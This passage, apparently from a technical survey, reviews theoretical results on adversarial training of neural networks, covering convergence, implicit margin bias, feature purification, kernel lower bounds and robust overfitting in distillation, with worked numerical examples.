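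The variance of the weights then shrinks at a constant rate, proportional to the attack radius and inversely proportional to the width. In networks without shortcuts, this can stop training. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the gradient's squared length by roughly the same factor ω, so ω has to stay close to 1. In a network with 20 layers, a drop in ω from 1 to 0.63 makes the gradient at the first layer about 100 times shorter. Shortcuts prevent this, and extra width delays it. On MNIST, with a per-pixel radius of 0.3, a 20-layer network without shortcuts failed to fit the training data at width 256 but succeeded at width 512. Ordinary training worked at every depth and width tested.

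Kumano and colleagues assume that the weights remain independent Gaussian variables close to their initial values, which they consider reasonable for about 160 steps in one of their settings. They don't prove that training converges, but their theory explains why adversarial training might get stuck early and gives a reason for using wide networks that is unrelated to the regret argument.

### The direction of the weights in the long run

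Another group of results describes the end of training. In a homogeneous network, such as a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, so predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector. Under a logistic or exponential loss, the weights of a network that fits its training data keep growing, and these results concern the direction they approach.

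For ordinary training, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) links this direction to the problem

minimize ½‖W‖² subject to y_i f(W, x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point

With infinitely small steps, the direction of the weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of this problem but may not be the best solution. The theorem applies only once the network classifies every training point correctly, so it assumes what the convergence theorems are meant to prove.

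Lv and Zhu (2022) prove the adversarial version in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. For homogeneous networks, they relate the limiting direction of the weights to a margin measured on adversarial examples instead of the original data. For deep linear networks on linearly separable data, they prove that the product of the weight matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier of the original data. These results describe the limit of training and don't bound the number of steps or the robust test error.

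Under Euclidean attacks, adversarial training of a linear network ends at the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, because an attack of radius 0.5 lowers the margin of every linear classifier of length 1 by exactly 0.5. Per-coordinate attacks can change which classifier has the largest margin. Suppose the classifiers (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have margins of 1.0 and 1.1. An attack that changes each coordinate by up to 0.5 reduces these to 0.5 and 0.4, so the first classifier now has the larger margin. Li et al. (2020) had shown in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers, the limit of adversarial training is the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin under the worst allowed perturbation of the data.

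In a non-linear network, a large margin as defined in the problem above does not ensure that the training points are far from the decision boundary. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) describes an example due to Frei and others in which the data form nearly uncorrelated clusters. Ordinary training finds a two-layer ReLU network that generalizes well but fails under small attacks, even though a much more robust two-layer network exists.

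### How slowly the margin improves

Even when the limit is robust, training may take very long to reach it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) proves this for ordinary training of a network with two ReLU neurons on two points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The most robust decision threshold is 0, which leaves a margin of 1 on each side.

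Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, the threshold at step t is a quantity that converges to a constant, divided by the difference between the two neurons' weights. The constant depends on the starting weights. The difference grows only like ln t because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves, so the margin approaches 1 at the rate 1/ln t for almost every choice of starting weights.

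If the constant is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09 after a million steps, and lowering it to 0.01 would take more than 10⁴⁴ steps. The authors call this rate prohibitively slow. But here the margin after a million steps is already 0.91, so the slow rate is a serious problem only if the constant is large or the last few percent matter. The authors expect larger networks to have the same problem, since a larger network can contain such a pair of neurons, but the theorem covers only the small network trained without attacks. Whether adversarial training is faster remains open.

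### Exact dynamics for a single weight vector

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies adversarial training of models with a single weight vector w, rather than wide networks. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussians, and each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a new example. The attack is the worst-case perturbation within Euclidean distance ρ, computed exactly. As the dimension and the number of samples grow in proportion, the adversarial risk on new data follows a predictable curve, which Sabelli computes from a system of differential equations.

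The regression case shows why the attack makes training harder to tune. For an input with clean error r, the loss is ½(|r| + ρ‖w‖)², as in the linear regression of Ribeiro and colleagues. Let e be the root-mean-square clean error. With one class of Gaussian inputs centred at zero, the average gradient works out to

(1 + 0.8ρ‖w‖/e) × (ordinary gradient) + (ρ² + 0.8ρe/‖w‖) × w

The first factor acts like a change in learning rate, and the second term pulls the weights toward zero, as a ridge penalty does. Sabelli proves that adversarial least squares is equivalent, up to constants, to ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and ridge penalty. With ρ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 1, the first factor is 1.08 when e = 1 and 9 when e = 0.01. A learning rate that is safe at first can therefore become too large as the fit improves. This fits Sabelli's result that no constant learning rate guarantees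 steady progress toward the minimizer, although one does for ordinary least squares without noise.

Sabelli shows that if the ratio of ‖w‖ to e converges, a fixed-point equation gives the limiting risk and the final weights solve a ridge regression. The paper doesn't prove that training always converges.

### General architectures, without an attack

The broadest recent convergence theorem outside the lazy regime is for ordinary rather than adversarial training. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Yuqing Wang, 2026) covers networks built from standard blocks, including transformers. It proves that, from almost every starting point, gradient descent with ordinary learning rates converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The learning rate depends on the depth and the narrowest layers, not on the largest width.

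The theorem covers a fixed training loss without adversarial inputs. Its proof doesn't carry over directly to adversarial training because it requires the network to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The worst-case robust loss has kinks, and the surrogate loss can be discontinuous.

### The assumptions side by side

The table lists what each result assumes and whether it guarantees robustness on training points or on new inputs. T is the number of training steps.

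| Result | Network | Data | Attack in training | Width | Robustness guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mianjy and Arora | Two layers, leaky ReLU | Linear margin above the attack radius | PGD on the reflected loss, or exact | Any | Test, but only up to a tolerance unless the attack is exact |
| Wang, Zhang and Arora | Two layers, smooth or ReLU | Two noisy clusters, d at least of order n² | Exact, Euclidean | Any if smooth, order log n for ReLU | Training and test |
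| Zhang, Wang and Arora | Two layers, smooth | Any | Nearly exact, any perturbation set | Order T | Test, if a robust network lies near the start |
| Kumano and colleagues | Deep, ReLU-like | Any | Upper bound on the attack's effect | Infinite | Neither, describes early training |
| Lv and Zhu | Deep homogeneous | Linearly separable for the deep linear result | Adversarial examples | Not part of the result | Neither, describes the limiting direction |
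| Sabelli | One weight vector | Gaussian mixture | Exact, Euclidean | Not applicable | Neither, predicts the test risk during training |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues | Two ReLU neurons | Two points | None | 2 | Training, at the rate 1/ln t |
| Yuqing Wang | General, including transformers | Broad class | None | Depends on the architecture | Neither |

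## How adversarial training changes the features a network learns

The convergence results in the previous section bound a loss or an error but don't describe what individual neurons respond to after training. A few proofs do, using synthetic data simple enough to track every neuron's weights and comparing ordinary with adversarial training. One of these proofs comes with a lower bound for the tangent kernel, which separates lazy training from feature learning more sharply than any earlier result in this report.

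### Sparse inputs and dense attacks

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use sparse coding, a common model of images and speech. Each input combines d hidden features M_1, …, M_d, which are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other:

x = z_1 M_1 + … + z_d M_d + noise

In each input, only about k of the coefficients z_j are nonzero, and those have absolute values between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of Σ_j w*_j z_j, where the w*_j are fixed numbers of order 1.

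Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 25, with every w*_j equal to 1, non-zero coefficients of ±0.2 and no noise. An input then has length 1, and its coefficients typically add up to about 1 or −1. A linear classifier that adds up all 10,000 coefficients is always right, but an attacker can change the sum by 1 by shifting every coefficient by 0.0001, a perturbation of length only 0.01. A classifier that adds up only the coefficients larger than 0.1 in absolute value ignores such shifts in the coefficients that are zero. To change its output by 1, the attacker has to change the 25 non-zero coefficients, which takes a perturbation of length 0.2.

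In general, the linear classifier fails at a radius of order 1/√d, while the classifier with a threshold is robust to anything well below 1/√k, which is the best possible. A two-layer ReLU network can compute the second kind of classifier:

f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(w_i·x − b) − ReLU(−w_i·x − b)]

The network needs a neuron with w_i = M_j for each feature M_j, and a bias b of about 1/(2√k) so that each neuron stays off unless its feature is present.

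### What ordinary training leaves in each neuron

Ordinary training nearly produces this network. It starts from tiny random weights, with slightly more neurons than input coordinates. By chance, some neurons are initially slightly more correlated with one feature than with any other. That correlation grows fastest, so these neurons end up pointing mostly along a single M_j, and their final weights have little to do with their initial ones.

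Once the loss starts to fall, each neuron also picks up a little of every other feature. Up to scale, a neuron for feature j becomes

w_i ≈ M_j + (k/d) · Σ_{j′≠j} w*_{j′} M_{j′}

and Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture. It comes from the gradient, which averages y·x over the examples that switch the neuron on. Every feature correlates with the label to about the same degree. The neuron is on in all the examples that contain feature j, but in only a fraction k/d of the examples that contain some other feature, so the other features enter with about k/d of the strength.

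In the example, each of the other 9,999 features has a coefficient of 0.0025. A natural input contains only 25 features with mixed signs, so the mixtures in the 25 active neurons together add about 0.06 to an output of about 1. An attack of length 0.16 spread evenly over all 10,000 features changes each active neuron's output by 0.04 through its mixture, so the 25 neurons together change the network's output by 1. Without the mixtures, the same attack would change the output by only 0.04.

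Because the mixtures barely affect natural inputs, ordinary training has no gradient that would remove them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that for k = d^0.36 the clean test error goes to 0 while the robust test error goes to 1, at a radius slightly below 1/√k. This holds even with unlimited data, a penalty on the weights and a super-polynomial number of steps, so overfitting is not the cause. The attack direction Σ_j w*_j M_j does not depend on the random start, so the same perturbation fools every network trained on this data. Allen-Zhu and Li offer this as an explanation for why attacks on one network often work on another.

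By the rough count in the example, the network fails at a radius of about √d/k² with the mixtures, compared with 1/√k with pure features. The mixtures reduce the radius only if k is above d^(1/3), and at k = d^0.36 the ratio between the two radii grows as just d^0.04. The theorem shows that such a weakness exists, but at moderate d the network keeps much of its robustness despite the mixtures.

### How adversarial training removes the mixtures

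The theorem on adversarial training starts from a network produced by ordinary training. For an attack radius slightly below 1/√k, the robust test error is close to zero after about k²/η steps of adversarial training, where η is the step size. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification, because adversarial training cleans up the features the network already has without adding or discarding any.

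The proof reuses the squared-distance argument behind the regret bound of Gao and colleagues, with a different comparison network.

1. Let g be the ordinarily trained network with all its mixtures deleted. It lies close to the current weights because the mixtures are small.
2. At each input, freeze the pattern of active neurons. The output is then linear in the weights. An attack of the allowed radius switches too few neurons to matter, so the error is of order 1/log d.
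3. On attacked inputs, g does about as well as the starting network does on clean ones. The regret argument then gives an average robust loss close to the starting network's clean loss, which is already small.
4. The same inequality keeps the weights about as close to g as they were at the start, so purification is a local change.

The second phase therefore resembles lazy training, but with features the network has already learned instead of random ones. Similarly, Loo and colleagues found that a linearized image classifier became robust only after the kernel had changed.

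This setting also closes the gap between the surrogate loss and the worst-case robust loss. Within the allowed radius, the network's output is almost linear in the perturbation, so one gradient step on the input finds a nearly worst-case perturbation. Training against that one-step attack then gives robustness against every attack of the same radius, which the regret theorems do not guarantee.

To simplify the problem, Allen-Zhu and Li fix the output weights at 1, raise the bias b by hand on a schedule, and add random noise inside each neuron to smooth the ReLU. They argue only informally that adversarial training from a random initialization would avoid the mixtures from the beginning.

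In CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-34, adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 reached similar robust accuracy from random weights (45.7%) and from ordinarily trained weights (46.0%). After ordinary training alone, the network had 93.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

To test purification, the researchers froze the lower layers of a robust network, retrained the remaining layers first on clean images and then on attacked ones, and compared the weights. After adversarial training, the neurons' weights correlated strongly with their weights after clean training and only weakly with their random starting weights. They stopped adversarial training once accuracy matched that of the original robust network, because neurons can drift and even swap places with longer training and weight decay. This stopping rule favours the finding that weights change little.

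### Why a fixed kernel cannot do the same

The companion theorem concerns the tangent kernel of the same kind of network. Its random weights w_i never change, and the classifier is

p(x) = Σ_i (v_i·x) · s_i(w_i·x)

where s_i is a smoothed switch that depends on the random neuron, and the vectors v_i are free. The inputs are as simple as possible. The features are the coordinate axes and there is no noise, so a linear classifier is perfect on clean data. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to τ.

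Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, when the width is polynomial in d, the robust test error is at least about 1/2 for every choice of the v_i. The result holds for some k equal to a small power of d and a perturbation radius of τ = k^−100. Adversarial training of the full network is robust at much larger radii, up to about k^−1.76. Polynomials of any fixed degree, including linear classifiers, also fail because they can be written in the kernel's form.

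A fixed kernel tends to be sensitive to many small changes made at once. For example, suppose an input has d = 10⁸ coordinates, of which k = 100 are non-zero with values of ±0.1, and the attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.001 against the label.

| Classifier | Typical output on a natural input | Change caused by the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of all coordinates | 1 | 100,000 |
| Sum of their cubes | 0.01 | 0.1 |
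| Sum of coordinates larger than 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 |

Cubing shrinks the small shifts far more than the large coordinates, but there are a million times as many shifts. A higher power helps only until a larger d brings the problem back. The perturbation also largely determines whether a random neuron is on, because the natural input contributes about 1 to w_i·x and a typical dense perturbation of this size contributes about 10. A neuron that has learned to point along a single feature receives 0.1 from the feature and only 0.001 from the attack.

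The proof makes this precise.

1. If p is right on the whole ball around an input z, its average over small random noise added to z + δ also has the right sign, for any shift δ of up to τ/2 per coordinate.
2. The averaging makes every neuron's switch gradual, so a power series can replace it. The terms shrink by a factor of about d^(−1/4) each, and only a constant number of them matter. The averaged p is effectively a polynomial of fixed degree.
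3. Some shift δ makes this polynomial large, say of size λ. The shift depends on p but not on the input.
4. Take √d inputs whose non-zero coordinates do not overlap. Adding each of them to δ changes the polynomial, and the total of these changes is at most about λ/τ^R, where R is the fixed degree. For nearly all of the inputs the change is therefore far below λ, provided τ^R is much larger than 1/√d.
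5. For those inputs, p has the same sign at δ + z and at δ − z. But z and −z have opposite labels, so p is wrong on at least one of them.

This lower bound is a stronger obstacle than the lazy-regime impossibility theorem of Wang and colleagues, which depends on the random initial function and a limit on how far neurons move. The lower bound involves no initial function and allows v_i of any length. It doesn't contradict the existence proofs for wide networks near initialization, because those proofs either allow a width exponential in d or fit only the balls around n training points, while the lower bound concerns the whole distribution.

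The theorem's quantitative conditions are far from practice. The proof requires τ^(100,000(C+1)) to be at least 1/d, where d^C bounds the width and C is above 1. With k = 10 and a radius the full network can withstand, d would need more than 350,000 digits. The constants can surely be improved, and the table shows the same effect at a much smaller d, but the theorem establishes the separation only in the limit. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial training on the initial kernel did no better than guessing, which is better evidence that the separation matters for images.

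### Robust features that are slow to learn

In the sparse coding model, every feature is useful and robust, and the vulnerability comes from the small contamination. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) instead divides each input into patches. For an image of class y, a few patches contain a strong robust feature αu_y, such as a cat's ears, and many patches contain a weak non-robust feature βv_y, such as faint texture. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, which is enough to replace the weak feature with that of another class but too little to erase the strong one.

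Their network has two layers, shares its weights across patches, and uses an activation that is cubic near zero and linear further out. Let A be a neuron's weight along u_y and B its weight along v_y. While both are small, ordinary training increases them at rates proportional to

A² · Σ α³ and B² · Σ β³

where the sums run over the robust and the non-robust patches. In Li and Li's simulation, each input has one robust patch with α = 2 and 15 non-robust patches with β = 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. If both weights start at 0.01, then by the time B reaches 1, A has reached only 0.021. The network now classifies the training data well through the weak feature, the gradient fades, and the robust feature stays almost unlearned.

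Li and Li prove that, in general, ordinary training drives clean test error to zero but leaves the network vulnerable to an attack that swaps one class's weak feature for another's. The attack makes the network misclassify almost every input and requires no knowledge of its weights.

Under adversarial training, the attack subtracts part of each feature, and it subtracts more as the network relies on the feature more. The two rates become proportional to

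A² · Σ α³(1 − a)³ and B² · Σ β³(1 − b)³

Here a and b are the fractions of the robust and non-robust features that the attack removes. They grow with A³ and B³ respectively, but a cannot exceed ε/α. In the simulation ε = 1.2, so the attack can remove at most 60% of the robust feature but all of the non-robust one.

If we ignore constants and use one neuron with the simulation's attack step of 1,000, b reaches 1 when B is 0.1, so B cannot grow past 0.1. When B is 0.08, A is still only 0.023, and the network is accurate only on clean inputs. But even under the maximum attack, A keeps growing at 0.4³ = 6.4% of its rate without an attack. When A reaches 0.5, B is still just under 0.1. The simulation showed the same two phases. For about 150 epochs the network mostly learned non-robust features and had zero robust accuracy, and then the robust feature and robust accuracy began to rise together.

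The corresponding theorem shows that adversarial training from a random start reaches robust test error close to zero, for a network whose width is only a power of log d. The theorem covers a one-step attack, and Li and Li leave deep networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

Ordinary training learns the non-robust features first in this example because their sum, 15, exceeds the robust feature's 8. With seven non-robust patches instead of 15, their sum would be 7, and ordinary training would learn the robust feature first. The theorem assumes that the weak features have the larger sum, so its relevance to real images depends on how well that assumption fits them. Li and Li tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN by rebuilding each dataset to keep only the features represented in an ordinarily trained network, or only those in an adversarially trained one. Ordinary training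 mainly learned the first kind, and adversarial training learned more of the second. The test is partly circular, since an adversarially trained network defined which features counted as robust.

According to feature purification, an ordinarily trained network already contains most of each robust feature, whereas in the patch model it has hardly learned them. The frozen kernels that Loo and colleagues fitted to clean images point to something in between. Ordinary training seems to produce some robust features, but adversarial training adds to them.

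### Good clean accuracy through memorized noise

Both theories predict that adversarial training leads to robustness on new inputs. In practice, image classifiers trained this way often reach good clean accuracy and near-perfect robustness on their training set but fail on many attacked test images. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, offer two explanations for this pattern.

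The first argument is about network size. Suppose a network with a number of weights polynomial in the input dimension D classifies clean data well. To make it robust on N training points, one can add a correction that outputs the right label inside the ball around each point and zero elsewhere. This takes about ND extra parameters, up to logarithms, as many as Li, Jin and colleagues needed to fit the balls alone. Extending their lower bound shows that a network that is also robust on new inputs can need exponentially many parameters in the worst case. Memorizing the balls can therefore take far fewer parameters than learning a robust rule, and Li and Li suggest that this may steer training toward memorization. The comparison only concerns which networks exist, not which ones training finds, and like the original lower bound, it may not apply to real images, which need not be a worst case.

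Experiments on network size are consistent with larger networks memorizing more easily. Widening a 34-layer residual network tenfold raised robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set from 64.2% to 99.6%.

The second explanation comes from analyzing the training dynamics on another patch model. One patch holds a signal, αw* or −αw* depending on the label, where w* is a unit vector, and the other patches hold random noise that varies between examples. The network raises each neuron's input to a power of at least two. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the clean loss and the loss under attack. The attack can move an input only along w*, by a distance of almost α.

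Li and Li's simulation uses 20 training examples, a signal and a noise patch each of length about 10, a cubic activation, and a weight of 0.9 on the attacked copies. The attack radius equals α, so the attack erases the signal completely. At the start of training, a typical neuron responds with a strength of about 0.1 to the signal and to any example's noise.

- The signal appears in all 20 examples, but only in the clean copies, which have a weight of 0.1.
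- The noise of one example appears in both copies, but the example is only 1/20 = 0.05 of the data.

The response to the signal therefore grows twice as fast at first. When it reaches 1, the response to the noise is about 0.18. The network then classifies the clean copies correctly, so their gradient fades. The attacked copies contain no signal, so their loss has hardly changed, and the network can reduce it only by learning the noise. The response to each example's noise takes about twice as long to reach 1 as the response to the signal did.

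The network then withstands the attack on every training example because it has memorized that example's noise. A new input's signal is enough for clean accuracy, but the network has not memorized the input's noise, so it has nothing left to classify it by once the attack erases the signal. Li and Li prove that the clean test error and the robust training error go to zero while the robust test error stays at about 1/2 or more. In the simulation, clean test accuracy was 98.5%, and robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on the test set.

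This outcome depends on an attack that removes nearly the whole signal. If the attack removed only half, the network could still classify the attacked copies by doubling its response to the signal, which in the calculation above takes a small fraction of the time that memorization takes. The 2024 theorem reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes an attack much smaller than the robust feature. The weaker attack seems more realistic for typical images and radii, which leaves open the question of where the memorization comes from.

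### Examples a network cannot learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, by Lee and Chung, gives an answer that doesn't require such a strong attack. In adversarial distillation, a small student network trains on attacked inputs to match the predictions of a robust teacher. A more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student.

The model has the same signal and noise patches, but there are now two robust signals, u and v. The student cannot represent v because Lee and Chung keep its weights orthogonal to v throughout training. The student can learn examples that contain u, but a few training examples contain only v as their robust signal. On those, its output starts near zero and can move away only if the student memorizes noise.

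Whether it does so depends on the teacher. If the teacher gives the correct class probability q, the loss pushes the student's output toward that class with strength q − σ(f), where f is the student's output in the direction of the correct class and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is the probability the student gives that class. At f = 0, this strength is 0.49 if q is 99% and zero if q is 50%. The confident teacher may be right because it has learned v, but the student can match its confidence only by memorizing.

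Lee and Chung prove three cases.

- With only learnable examples, adversarial training gives a robust test error close to zero.
- With a few unlearnable ones, a number between a constant and a multiple of log d, it gives a robust test error of about 1/2 or more on new learnable inputs. Distillation from a confident teacher does the same.
- With an uncertain teacher, the error stays close to zero for longer than it takes a student to memorize the noise in the second case.

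Memorizing a single example is enough to make the network vulnerable, because the attacker can add the memorized noise pattern to any new input and overpower the signal. Robust overfitting here requires particular training examples, whereas in Fu and Wang's kernel account it happens even on noise-free data because the effect of the attack gradually fades during training.

Like Wang, Zhang and Arora's theorem on noisy labels, this one needs an input dimension of at least about the square of the number of training examples, which image datasets are far from having. The attack during training again acts only on the signal patch. A student that can never represent v is a crude model of limited capacity, though Lee and Chung have evidence that capacity matters. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and counted the training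 images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their best epoch. The count was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a wide 34-layer residual network.

They then compared two strong teachers across five distillation methods. The table gives averages over the methods. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, from 0 to 2.30 for ten equally likely classes.

| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student's final accuracy against AutoAttack | Drop in robust accuracy from best to last epoch |
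| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 0.059 | 40.7% | 7.2 points |
| Uncertain | 1.882 | 50.6% | 0.5 points |

The two teachers may differ in more than their entropy, so the table alone doesn't isolate the cause. Across a larger collection of public robust models, the teacher's entropy on these images correlated strongly with the student's final robustness, while the teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with it. Lee and Chung also varied the share of unlearnable images in CIFAR-10 subsets from 0 to 20%. As the share rose, plain adversarial training and the confident teacher's student overfitted more severely, while the uncertain teacher's student stayed stable. That student's robust accuracy on the training set levelled off below 100%, as expected if it didn't fit the unlearnable images.
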